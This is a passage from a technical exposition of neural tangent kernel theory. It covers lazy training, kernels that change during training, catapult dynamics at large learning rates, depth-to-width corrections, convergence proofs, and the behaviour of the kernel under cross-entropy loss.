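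The linearized networks also did worse than older methods that train a linear model on fixed features, the best of which reached 84.2%. Chizat and colleagues conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of convolutional networks. They accept that networks with standard initialization become lazy as every layer grows without bound, but argue that networks that perform well are far from this limit.

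Low training accuracy complicates the comparison. A linearized network with far more weights than data should be able to fit its training set, but these fitted little more than half of it. Chizat and colleagues traced the problem to the tangent kernel. For 500 images with ten outputs each, VGG-11's kernel has 5,000 eigenvalues. The largest ten or so were about ten times the rest, which fell off roughly like 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, so most error patterns shrink very slowly. Images of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, which suggests that the architecture causes it rather than the photographs. Part of the gap of 28 to 34 percentage points therefore reflects unfinished training, but the experiment does not show how much.

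### Later comparisons

Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, trained the linearized model directly instead of using a large α. They studied two older convolutional networks, LeNet and AlexNet, with the squared loss, and list their test accuracies beside results for infinite-width kernels:

| Network | Data | Standard | Linearized |
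|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide | MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet | ten kinds of snake from ImageNet | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times as wide | ten kinds of snake from ImageNet | 57.0% | 39.2% |
| 21-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 64.1% (infinite width) |
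| The same with global average pooling | CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 77.1% (infinite width) |

Linearized LeNet at its original width could not have fitted CIFAR-10, because its 60,000 or so weights would have to satisfy 500,000 equations, one for each pair of image and output. A wider network has enough weights, but Samarin and colleagues found that in practice the gradients still span far fewer directions than there are gradients. The last two rows, where the gap is 6 to 12 points, better indicate what a lazy network could achieve with unlimited training, because kernel regression can solve for the fit directly.

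*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) similarly reports that on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, linearized versions of a small fully connected network and two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, still performed significantly worse than the original networks after 200 epochs. Atanasov and colleagues found that performance on common tasks improved as they moved away from the lazy end of the range they tested.

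The best evidence on the other side is a wide residual network that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which behaved much like its linearized model. Samarin and colleagues point out that the network seems to have reached slightly less than 80% training accuracy, and that a gap in test accuracy between the two models appears to open towards the end of the run. Their agreement up to that point does not show that they would have performed equally well if fully trained.

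The advantage of standard training also depends on the architecture and the amount of data. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks usually did better on real images in the lazy regime, whereas convolutional networks trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 did better outside it. According to *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025), tangent-kernel regression does about as well as the network on CIFAR-10 up to roughly 10,000 examples. On synthetic targets that depend on a few hidden directions or build up in stages, it falls well behind the network after about 1,000 examples.

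### The objection from curvature

Liu and colleagues accept that rescaling a model makes its training lazy, but deny that this explains why wide networks have a nearly constant kernel. They divide κ for a scaled model into two factors:

$$\kappa = \underbrace{\Big\|f(w_0)-\frac y\alpha\Big\|}_{A}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\|D^2f(w_0)\|}{\|J(w_0)\|^2}}_{B} .$$

If the initial output is zero, a large α makes A small and does not change B. Liu and colleagues note that this amounts to training the original model on targets divided by α, which nobody does in practice. In the NTK parameterization, a wide network's initial output and targets are both of ordinary size, so A does not shrink, but B falls as 1/√m because the Hessian shrinks with width.

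The argument about Euclidean displacement applies here too. Rescaling keeps the weights within a distance of order 1/α of their initial values, and any smooth function is nearly linear in a small enough ball. A wide network in the NTK parameterization, however, is nearly linear in a ball of any fixed radius. *Fit without fear* (2021) likewise attributes this near-linearity to the network's structure as well as its size.

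Liu and colleagues are right that the theorems for large α do not apply directly to an ordinary wide network, which has no such factor and does not start at zero output. But Chizat and colleagues' calculation for two-layer networks does not rely on those theorems. It bounds the second derivative, as do Liu and colleagues, who acknowledge that the calculation differs from the rescaling argument.

### One training run, two explanations

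A special case shows how close the two accounts are. Zhao suggests thinking of width as the duplication of features. Take a network of n neurons, $f_n=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_i\phi(\theta_i)$, with zero initial output. Make k copies of every neuron, so that the width is m = kn, and change the factor to 1/√m as the NTK parameterization requires. The output becomes

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{kn}}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(\theta_i)=\sqrt k\,f_n .$$

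Identical copies receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Under gradient flow, each copy moves exactly as the corresponding neuron of the small network would if the small network's output were multiplied by α = √k and its loss divided by α². The wide network and the rescaled small network therefore compute the same function throughout training, but κ splits into its factors differently for the two networks. $B_n$ is the factor B for the small network before rescaling.

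| | Small network, output times √k | Wide network with k copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | ‖y‖/√k | ‖y‖ |
| B | $B_n$ | $B_n$/√k |
| κ | ‖y‖$B_n$/√k | ‖y‖$B_n$/√k |
| Displacement | of order 1/√k | of order 1 |

In the first description, the targets are small compared with the model's scale and the weights barely move. In the second, the targets have ordinary size, the weight vector moves a fixed distance, and the model has little curvature. Both descriptions are correct, and the distances differ because the wide network has k copies of each movement, which multiplies the Euclidean length by √k.

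In real wide networks, neurons are initialized independently, so for them this argument is an analogy rather than a proof. Liu and colleagues' account applies to them more directly because it requires neither copies nor zero initial output, and it also covers deep networks. The scaling account explains three things that Liu and colleagues did not set out to explain: why a model with two weights can be lazy, why larger initial weights make training lazier, and why the same wide network stops being lazy when the factor 1/√m becomes 1/m.

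Both sides agree on the mathematics, since they use κ and would calculate the same value for any given network, but they disagree about what to call the cause of laziness. Increasing the width makes a network lazy when the output factor is 1/√m, and so does increasing the factor at a fixed width. *The lazy (NTK) and rich ($\mu$P) regimes* (2024) reverses Liu and colleagues' order of explanation, deriving the vanishing curvature of a deep linear network from the assumption that its training is lazy.

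Small weight movements alone do not guarantee a constant kernel. Liu and colleagues pass the output of a wide network through a nonlinear function. If both networks start with the same weights and those weights move in the same way, the original network's kernel stays nearly constant, while the new network's kernel changes by an amount that does not shrink with width. The criterion κ differs between the two networks because the nonlinear output adds a second derivative of order 1. Subtracting the new network's initial output and multiplying the result by a large α would make its training lazy again.

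## Wide networks whose kernel changes during training

A tangent kernel can change by an amount that does not shrink with the width $m$, even when every weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest example, a wide network with a nonlinear output.

### A nonlinear function on the output

Let $f$ be a wide network with a linear output, in the NTK parameterization, and let $\tilde f=\psi(f)$ for a smooth function ψ. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\tilde f$ is $\psi'(f)\nabla f$, so the new kernel is

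$$\tilde K_{ik} = \psi'(f_i)\,\psi'(f_k)\,K_{ik},$$

where $f_i$ is the inner network's output on example i. The inner kernel $K$ stays nearly constant. But training has to move $f_i$ from its random initial value to one that fits the target, and the slope of ψ generally differs between those two points unless ψ is a straight line.

Differentiating again gives the Hessian of the output:

$$\tilde H = \psi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \psi'(f)\,H .$$

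The second term shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, because $H$ does. The first term's norm, $|\psi''(f)|\,\|\nabla f\|^2$, does not shrink, because the gradient's length is of order 1 at every width.

In the ±1 example, where $f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_jw_j$, the first term has entries $\psi''(f)\,a_ia_j/m$. These are smaller than the diagonal entries of a one-hidden-layer network's Hessian, which are of order $1/\sqrt m$. But along the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, the contributions of all $m^2$ entries have the same sign and add up.

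For instance, take $\psi(z)=z+\tfrac12\sin z$, with an inner output $f$ that starts at 0 and a target of π. Since $\psi(\pi)=\pi$, the inner output has to rise to π. Each weight has an initial size of about 1 and moves by $\pi/\sqrt m$, or about 0.03 at m = 10,000. The slope $1+\tfrac12\cos f$ falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the kernel falls from 2.25 to 0.25 at every width.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the kernel changed during training on 60 synthetic examples in three classes, where each input was a single number around −10, 0 or 10. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, at widths from 30 to 1,000,000, until the loss was below 0.0001. At each width they averaged the largest relative change in the kernel over ten runs. With a linear output, the change approached zero as the width grew. It stayed large at every width when the output passed through swish, a smooth function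 similar to the ReLU, or through softmax, which turns the outputs into class probabilities.

The linear and softmax networks came from the same training runs and had identical weights throughout, so only the softmax can account for the difference. The softmax network's kernel must have nearly vanished by the end of training, because a loss below 0.0001 means that almost all the probability is on the correct classes, where the softmax is almost flat.

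### A narrow layer between wide ones

A narrow hidden layer has the same effect, even if the output is linear. Liu and colleagues analyse a network with three hidden layers, of which the first and third have m neurons and the second has only one. The middle neuron is linear, and the others have the activation function $\tfrac12z^2$. Let $h$ be the value of the middle neuron. Every neuron above it receives a multiple of $h$ and squares it, so the whole network reduces to

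$$f=\tfrac12\,q\,h^2, \qquad q=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m c_j b_j^2 ,$$

where $b_j$ and $c_j$ are the weights into and out of neuron j in the third layer. The value $h$ is itself the output of a wide network with a nearly constant gradient, and the upper layers act on it as a nonlinear output function. The Hessian with respect to the lower weights therefore contains the term $q\,\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top$. For an input of 1, $\|\nabla h\|^2$ is about 1.75, and $q$ is approximately normal with standard deviation 1.7, so the norm of this term does not shrink with m.

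The kernel for this input is close to $1.75\,h^2(q^2+h^2)$ in a wide network. Suppose $h$ and $q$ both start at 1, so the output is 0.5, and the target is 2. Gradient flow raises $h$ to about 1.48 and $q$ to about 1.83, so the kernel grows from 3.5 to about 21. Each weight still moves only by order $1/\sqrt m$.

Liu and colleagues also state that the Hessian's norm has a positive lower bound throughout a ball of any fixed radius. This bound cannot hold at every point in a large ball, because a displacement of length 2 is usually enough to bring both $q$ and $h$ to zero, where the Hessian vanishes. The bound is plausible at initialization, and the kernel's growth in the example does not depend on it.

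In the experiment, the outer layers had 10,000 ReLU neurons each and the middle layer had between 3 and 1,000. The relative change in the kernel was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the middle layer's width, so the narrowest layer determines how lazy the training is. Making the middle layer 100 times as wide reduced the change about tenfold.

### Learning rates above the small-step limit

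Individual weights barely move in these examples, but a large learning rate can make them move far, however wide the network is. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* with an exactly solvable model, the widened two-layer network $f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j u_jv_j$ with kernel $K=\frac1m\sum_j(u_j^2+v_j^2)$. They train it on one example with target 0, so the residual is $f$.

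One gradient step changes the weights to

$$u_j' = u_j-\frac{\eta f}{\sqrt m}\,v_j, \qquad v_j' = v_j-\frac{\eta f}{\sqrt m}\,u_j .$$

Multiplying these out and summing over the neurons gives exact equations for the output and the kernel:

$$f_{t+1}=\Big(1-\eta K_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{m}\Big)f_t, \qquad K_{t+1}=K_t-\frac{\eta f_t^2}{m}\,(4-\eta K_t).$$

If $f$ stays of order 1, both terms containing $1/m$ are negligible. The kernel then stays constant, and each step multiplies the output by $1-\eta K_0$, as in the linearized model. The output shrinks if $\eta$ is below $2/K_0$.

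If η lies between $2/K_0$ and $4/K_0$, the factor $1-\eta K_0$ is below −1, so the output alternates in sign and grows in size. Once its size reaches about √m, the terms containing $f^2/m$ are of order 1. Since $\eta K$ is below 4, the kernel then falls until $\eta K$ is below 2, after which the output shrinks. The table shows this for m = 10,000, $f_0=1$, $K_0=2$ and η = 1.5, where the kernel has to fall below 2/η ≈ 1.33.

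| Step | Output | Loss | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 125 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 52.2 | 1,361 | 1.80 |
| 7 | −56.7 | 1,609 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 52 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | 0.15 |

The linearized model's error doubles at every step at the same learning rate and reaches about a billion after 30 steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the network's escape from this instability the catapult effect.

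The escape is guaranteed in this model. While $\eta K$ is below 4, every step lowers the kernel by at least $(\eta f_t^2/m)(4-\eta K_0)$. The kernel is a sum of squares and cannot become negative, so these reductions add up to at most $K_0$, and

$$\sum_t f_t^2 \le \frac{mK_0}{\eta\,(4-\eta K_0)} .$$

An infinite sum of squared outputs can be finite only if the output goes to zero. At learning rates above $4/K_0$, the kernel grows instead of shrinking, and training diverges.

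The weights move far from their initial values. The norm of the full weight vector is $\sqrt{mK}$, which falls from 141 to 39 in the example. The displacement is therefore more than 100, and the relative displacement is at least 73%. With a very small learning rate, the same network fits the same target with a displacement of about 0.7.

Greater width only delays the catapult. The output doubles at each step until it reaches about √m, which takes about seven steps at m = 10,000 and ten at m = 1,000,000. Over any fixed number of steps, the change in the kernel still vanishes as m grows, so the catapult does not contradict the theorem of Jacot and colleagues. Lewkowycz and colleagues let the number of steps grow like log m so that the catapult still appears in the infinite-width limit.

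Lee and colleagues' theorem for small steps does not cover any of these learning rates, because it requires η to be below $2/(\lambda+\lambda_{\max})$, which is always less than $2/\lambda_{\max}$. Here λ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel. With one training example the two eigenvalues are equal, so for $K_0=2$ the theorem covers rates below 0.5, while the linearized model converges at rates up to 1 and the network itself at rates up to 2.

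With many examples, the error grows fastest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the catapult lowers that eigenvalue. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for the same pattern in practical networks trained on the squared loss, including a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. At learning rates η below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, with $\lambda_{\max}$ measured at initialization, the largest eigenvalue hardly changed. Between $2/\lambda_{\max}$ and $4/\lambda_{\max}$, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the eigenvalue ended below 2/η, after first rising in the residual network. ReLU networks could train at rates up to about $12/\lambda_{\max}$, a limit that the theory does not explain.

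After the catapult, the kernel becomes nearly constant again. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained on 512 MNIST images, a model linearized at step 10 matched the network's accuracy for learning rates up to about $4/\lambda_{\max}$. Training in this range is therefore linear after the first few steps, which move the weights far from their initial values.

Networks trained at these rates often predicted new data better, and in every comparison with a fixed number of steps, the best learning rate was above $2/\lambda_{\max}$. Part of that advantage comes from larger steps covering more distance. When Lewkowycz and colleagues fixed the product of learning rate and number of steps, a convolutional network did equally well at small and large rates, while the wide residual network still did best at a large one. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*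 (2020) also finds a catapult effect for classification losses, if the classes meet certain conditions on how well they can be separated.

### Depth that grows with width

The theorems about constant kernels hold the depth L fixed while the width m grows. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) let both grow and showed that whether the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network stays nearly constant depends on the ratio L/m.

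Small random errors accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose that the weights have variance 2/m, which keeps the average squared length of the signal constant. The squared length is then multiplied at each layer by the average of m independent terms $2\max(0,g)^2$, where g is a standard normal number. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the average has mean 1 and variance 5/m. After L layers, the mean of the squared length is unchanged, but its second moment has grown by a factor of

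$$\Big(1+\frac5m\Big)^L\approx e^{5L/m}.$$

For ten layers of 10,000 neurons each, this factor is 1.005, and the squared length is nearly the same in every random draw. For 100 layers of 100 neurons each, it is about 130, so a few draws give very large values and most give small ones.

The tangent kernel is a sum of products of such factors, and Hanin and Nica proved that the ratio of its second moment to its squared mean is also of order $e^{5L/m}$. Two networks that differ only in their random weights can therefore start with very different kernels when the depth $L$ is comparable to the width $m$, even if both are large.

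They also calculated how much the first gradient step on a single example changes the kernel in the NTK parameterization. For inputs with entries of ordinary size, the relative change is of order $\eta L^2/m$ as long as L/m is not large. The kernel grows in proportion to L, so a stable learning rate has to shrink like 1/L, and the relative change is then of order L/m. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also finds that the leading corrections to infinite-width predictions scale with depth divided by width.

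Hanin and Nica note that gradient-based training is numerically unstable unless L/m is fairly small. They conjecture that, for some range of small but nonzero L/m, a network is stable enough to train and its kernel still adapts to the data.

These results apply to weights of variance exactly 2/m. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) extends them to variance $\sigma^2/m$ for any $\sigma^2$, in the standard parameterization. Each ReLU layer multiplies the average squared length of the signal by $\sigma^2/2$, and backpropagation through the layer multiplies that of the gradient by the same factor. Gradients therefore vanish with depth if $\sigma^2$ is below 2 (the ordered phase) and explode if it is above 2 (the chaotic phase). The boundary at $\sigma^2 = 2$ is called the edge of chaos.

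The table gives the standard deviation of a diagonal kernel entry at initialization as a percentage of its mean. I calculated the values from their limiting formulas for a very deep and wide network. The boundary column assumes that the input has as many entries as a hidden layer has neurons.

| Depth divided by width | Ordered | Boundary | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 51% | 67% |
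| 1 | 0% | 470% | 740% |

In the ordered phase, only the layers near the output contribute noticeably to the kernel. With $\sigma^2=1$, the common choice of variance 1/m, each layer's biases contribute half as much as those of the layer above, and the contributions 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2. The weights contribute almost nothing in a deep network, because the signal has faded by the time it reaches the upper layers. The kernel depends on about ten layers however deep the network is, and the random errors of those layers average out as m grows.

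Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that when depth and width grow together, the relative change in the kernel after one gradient step on one example goes to zero in the ordered phase and to infinity in the chaotic phase. The change goes to infinity partly because they hold the learning rate constant while the kernel grows exponentially with depth. For training to be stable, the learning rate would have to shrink as fast as the kernel grows.

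Their earlier experiments with gradient descent are consistent with this division. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020), Seleznova and Kutyniok found that training changed the kernel only a little in the ordered phase, at any depth, whereas in the chaotic phase the change was large and grew with depth. In the 2022 paper, they trained ReLU networks with 20 layers of width 300 on MNIST using Adam. The kernel changed even in the ordered phase, and its entries for pairs of images from the same class grew relative to those for pairs from different classes. The theorem does not cover this case because it concerns a single step of plain gradient descent.

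A constant kernel is also of little use in a very deep ordered network. The upper layers receive almost the same signal for every input, so all entries of the kernel are nearly equal and its smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. Gradient descent can raise or lower all the outputs together but can hardly separate them. Seleznova and Kutyniok found that such networks quickly become untrainable as depth increases.

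### Fitting the data without a constant kernel

Although the deep ordered network has a constant kernel and cannot fit its data, other networks can fit theirs while their kernels change. Under gradient flow, the residual shrinks exponentially as long as the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ stays above some positive number, however much the kernel otherwise changes. Proofs for lazy networks use the kernel's near-constancy to keep this eigenvalue away from zero, but there are other ways to do this.

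For the network with a nonlinear output, Liu and colleagues write the new kernel as the old one multiplied on both sides by a diagonal matrix of the output function's slopes. If every slope is at least ρ in size, the new kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least ρ² times the old one's. They prove that gradient descent with a small enough step then reaches zero squared loss at an exponential rate when the network is wide enough. The function $z+\tfrac12\sin z$ has a slope of at least ½ everywhere, so the network in the earlier example fits its target even though its kernel falls by 89%. Softmax and swish do not satisfy the condition because both are flat in places, but the networks that used them also trained successfully, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

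This proof still relies on the weights staying close to their initial values, which keeps the inner kernel well conditioned. Two proofs from 2026 do not use this property of the weights.

### Noise that preserves the distribution of the weights

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, add random noise and weight decay to gradient flow:

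$$dw=-\nabla F\,dt-\frac1\beta\,\Lambda w\,dt+\sqrt{\frac2\beta}\;dB .$$

Here F is the squared loss averaged over the examples, B is Brownian motion, and a larger β means less noise. The diagonal matrix Λ contains one over the initial variance of each weight.

Without the loss term, noise and weight decay would balance exactly. Each weight would eventually become almost independent of its initial value, but the joint distribution of the weights would stay the same as at initialization. Weights drawn from that distribution typically give a well-conditioned kernel, so the kernel would stay well-conditioned even after the weights had moved far from their initial values.

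The loss term changes the distribution only to a limited extent. Tsipory and colleagues show that an event with probability p at initialization has probability at most of order $p^{c/\beta}$ at any later time, for some constant c. In a wide network, the initial kernel is badly conditioned with probability at most about $e^{-cm/(N\log N)}$. This remains tiny when raised to the power c/β if m is much larger than βN log N.

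Noise also prevents the loss from reaching zero. The average loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on β, to a floor proportional to 1/β. In the standard parameterization, getting below a fixed target requires β of at least order N for one hidden layer and N² for deeper networks. The width must therefore be at least of order N² or N³, respectively, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 examples, that is a million or a billion neurons before constants. These widths are larger than those in the best proofs where the weights stay close to their initial values, which Tsipory and colleagues cite as $N^{5/3}$ and N².

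The theorem assumes a fixed depth, no biases, inputs of equal length and bounded targets. The activation function must be smooth, equal zero at zero, and have bounded first and second derivatives. In the last hidden layer, it must also be bounded. Tanh meets these conditions, but ReLU doesn't. The inputs must also be distinct enough that random hidden neurons respond differently to them. Tsipory and colleagues express this as the requirement that a matrix like the limiting kernel has a positive smallest eigenvalue.

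For one hidden layer, they also prove convergence to zero loss if the noise stops after a suitable time and training continues with plain gradient flow. In the standard parameterization, the probability of convergence approaches 1 if the input dimension grows more slowly than √N. The proof for this last stage relies on the weights staying close to their values at the end of the noisy stage, rather than to their initial values.

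Experiments with one hidden layer, for β between 10N and 100N, confirm that the loss levels off at a value proportional to 1/β. The direction of the Jacobian changed substantially during noisy training, so the network had left the lazy regime.

### One wide block and almost any initialization

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, studies ordinary, noiseless gradient descent on the squared loss. The result covers networks built from feed-forward, convolutional and attention blocks with residual connections, including transformers that normalize the input to each block. The blocks must be real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. This condition allows GELU and tanh activations but excludes ReLU.

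Only the last feed-forward block needs to be wide. For N examples whose inputs and outputs have d entries, it is enough for that block to have more than Nd hidden neurons, or more than 10,000 when N = 1,000 and d = 10. At that width, the Jacobian can have full rank, which means that for any small change in the outputs, some small change in the weights produces it. The Jacobian then has full rank for almost all weights and almost all inputs, because an analytic function that is nonzero somewhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Wherever the Jacobian has full rank, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is positive. Wang shows that gradient descent from almost every initialization avoids the exceptional weights at every step, provided that the scale of the blocks is adjusted by an arbitrarily small amount and finitely many learning rates are excluded.

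Keeping an eigenvalue positive at every step is a much weaker condition than keeping it bounded away from zero, since a positive eigenvalue could shrink as fast as the loss or faster. So the theorem guarantees that the loss decreases until the length of its gradient falls below a chosen tolerance, but not that the loss reaches zero. The learning rate must also be below 2 divided by a bound on the curvature of the loss in a ball that contains the whole path, so a more sharply curved loss requires smaller steps. The size of this ball depends on a condition that compares the direction of the gradient with the direction to some stationary point. Every differentiable loss with a stationary point satisfies the condition for some constant, but in the default case the constant grows as the tolerance shrinks, which makes the ball larger and the guaranteed learning rate smaller.

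Wang proves separately that any stationary point outside the exceptional set fits the data exactly. At a stationary point, $J^\top r=0$, so the residual $r$ is zero if $J$ has full rank. Gradient descent can still approach a point in the exceptional set without entering the set, and the loss at that point may be positive.

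## Classification with cross-entropy loss

Under squared loss, the residual shrinks exponentially, so the steps of gradient descent add up to a finite distance even if training never stops. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, under which the steps can add up to an infinite distance.

With two classes, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, and the sign of the output f gives the predicted class. The cross-entropy, also called the logistic loss, is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. It falls as $yf$ grows but never reaches zero, so if the data can be fitted perfectly, no finite outputs minimize it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that the weight vector of a linear classifier trained on such data grows without limit, while its direction converges very slowly, typically with an error of order 1/log t after time t.

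### One weight, then many

Take a model with a single weight w, which is also its output, and one example with label +1. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}} .$$

Starting from w = 0, the solution satisfies $w+e^w = t+1$, so w is close to log t when t is large. The weight's speed falls like 1/t, so the total distance it travels grows without bound. Under squared loss, the speed would fall like $e^{-t}$ and the distance would stay finite.

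The ±1 network has output $\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_jw_j$, where the signs $a_j$ are fixed. Its tangent kernel is 1, so its output obeys the same equation. If the output starts at zero, the displacement of the weight vector equals the output and grows like $\log t$, and each weight moves about $\log t/\sqrt m$. These displacements are for the NTK parameterization, but the relative displacement is the same in the standard parameterization.

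| Time t | Output and displacement | Loss | Relative displacement, m = 100 | Relative displacement, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 22% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 138% | 14% |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 10⁻¹² | 276% | 28% |

Large width therefore keeps the weights close to their initial values up to any fixed time, or until the loss falls to any fixed value, but not forever. At m = 10,000, the displacement doesn't reach the initial length until t is about $e^{100}$.

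The ±1 network is linear in its weights, so its kernel stays constant however far the weights move. The kernel of the widened two-layer network $f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j u_jv_j$, by contrast, changes with the output according to $K_t^2=K_0^2+\frac4m(f_t^2-f_0^2)$. This relation holds for any loss because the slope of the loss cancels in the derivation. Under cross-entropy the output grows without limit, so the kernel does too.

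How soon this matters depends on the width and the target loss. If the kernel starts at 2 and the output at 0, reaching a loss of 10⁻⁴ raises the kernel by 36% at m = 100 but by only 0.4% at m = 10,000. The kernel doubles when the output reaches $\sqrt{3m}$. At m = 10,000, the loss is then about 10⁻⁷⁵, which is too small to represent in single precision.

In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in diagonal linear networks. These networks multiply each input coordinate by $u_k^D-v_k^D$, where D is the depth and the weights $u_k$ and $v_k$ all start at α. With the loss $e^{-yf}$, which is closely related to cross-entropy, training follows the linearized model as long as log(1/loss) is small compared with $\alpha^D$, and departs from it when the two are of the same order. For α = 10 and D = 2, log(1/loss) equals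 $\alpha^D$ when the loss is $e^{-100}$, or about 10⁻⁴³.

The order in which α and the training time go to infinity therefore matters. If α goes to infinity first, the network ends up with the same classifier as its linearized model. If the training time goes to infinity first, the resulting classifier is generally different, and in the two-layer diagonal network it tends to use few input coordinates. Under squared loss, the order doesn't matter. In simulations at moderate α and realistic training losses, Moroshko and colleagues found that neither limit described the classifier well.

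### No uniform bound over all time

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that this failure is general for fully connected and residual ReLU networks in the NTK parameterization. At every finite width, some entry of the tangent kernel eventually differs from its infinite-width value by at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{2N^2},$$

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the N training examples. The bound does not depend on m, so the kernel cannot stay uniformly close to its limit over all time, as it does under squared loss.

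The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed that close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above a positive constant. Gradient flow would then drive the loss towards zero and every training output to infinity. But a network with bounded gradients cannot produce unbounded outputs in this way. In the widened two-layer network, this follows from $u^2+v^2\ge2|uv|$, which implies that K is at least $2|f|/\sqrt m$.

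For 1,000 examples, the guaranteed difference is only λ divided by two million, which is enough to rule out uniform convergence but would hardly affect training. Yu and colleagues saw much larger changes in experiments. They trained a network of width 2,000 on six equally spaced points on a circle, with alternating labels, for 10,000 epochs. The outputs at all six points kept growing, and the kernel moved away from its initial value. A network of width 500 that separated odd from even MNIST digits also showed a diverging kernel over 100,000 epochs. Whether the kernel goes to infinity, and how fast, remains unproved.

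### Real networks and their linearized models

Lee and colleagues proved their bounds only for squared loss, but they also compared networks with linearized models under cross-entropy. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of width 2,048 on 50,000 MNIST images in ten classes, using SGD with momentum and batches of 64. The network and its linearized model had similar loss and accuracy, and their outputs for individual images were also similar.

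Some outputs kept growing late in training. In a second experiment, with tanh networks on two classes of CIFAR-10, the outputs of the network and its linearized model drifted apart late in training. The gap became large if the two models already differed noticeably before the steady growth began, as they did for narrow networks. Wider networks began to diverge from their linearized models later.

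Cross-entropy does not close gaps between two models' outputs. For a single training example with label +1 and a constant kernel K, the output at late times t is close to log(Kt). Two models whose kernels differ by 10% therefore keep outputs about 0.1 apart, whereas squared loss would bring both to the same target. If the network's kernel also keeps changing, the gap can grow.

### Stopping at a target loss

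Training stops in practice, so a guarantee that holds until the loss is small enough may suffice. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, proved such a guarantee for the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues. The required width grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of a logarithm) in the number of examples and in one over the target loss.

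Their assumption concerns a margin γ. Suppose that we may assign to every possible initial weight vector w a direction $\bar v(w)$ of length at most 1. The assumption is that some assignment satisfies

$$y_i\,\mathbb E_w\big[\,\bar v(w)\cdot x_i\;\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x_i>0\}\,\big]\ \ge\ \gamma \qquad\text{for every training example } i .$$

If each neuron j moves by $a_j\bar v(w_j)/\sqrt m$, where $a_j$ is its fixed output sign, the total displacement of the weights has length at most 1. In the infinitely wide linearized model, this single displacement shifts every training output towards its label by at least γ. Since a random neuron is active on a given input with probability ½, γ is at most ½.

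For a target loss ε and a parameter δ, define

$$\rho = \frac4\gamma\Big(\sqrt{2\ln(4N/\delta)}+\ln(4/\varepsilon)\Big).$$

If $m\ge4096\,\rho^2/\gamma^6$ and the learning rate η is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ the average loss over the first $T=\lceil2\rho^2/(\eta\varepsilon)\rceil$ steps is at most ε. During these steps, no neuron's weight vector moves farther than

$$\frac{4\rho}{\gamma\sqrt m}.$$

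The proof compares the trained weights with a reference point, which lies at most ρ from the initial weights in the direction given by the margin assumption. While the neurons stay close to their initial values, few activation patterns change, and the reference point has a loss of at most ε/4 in the model linearized at the current weights. Let Q be the average over the examples of $1/(1+e^{y_if_i})$, the probability the network gives to the wrong class. Each gradient step then moves the weights by at least ¾γηQ in this direction, while no neuron moves farther than $\eta Q/\sqrt m$. The comparison with the reference point limits the total movement in this direction to about 2.4ρ. This limits the sum of ηQ over all steps, and therefore how far each neuron can move.

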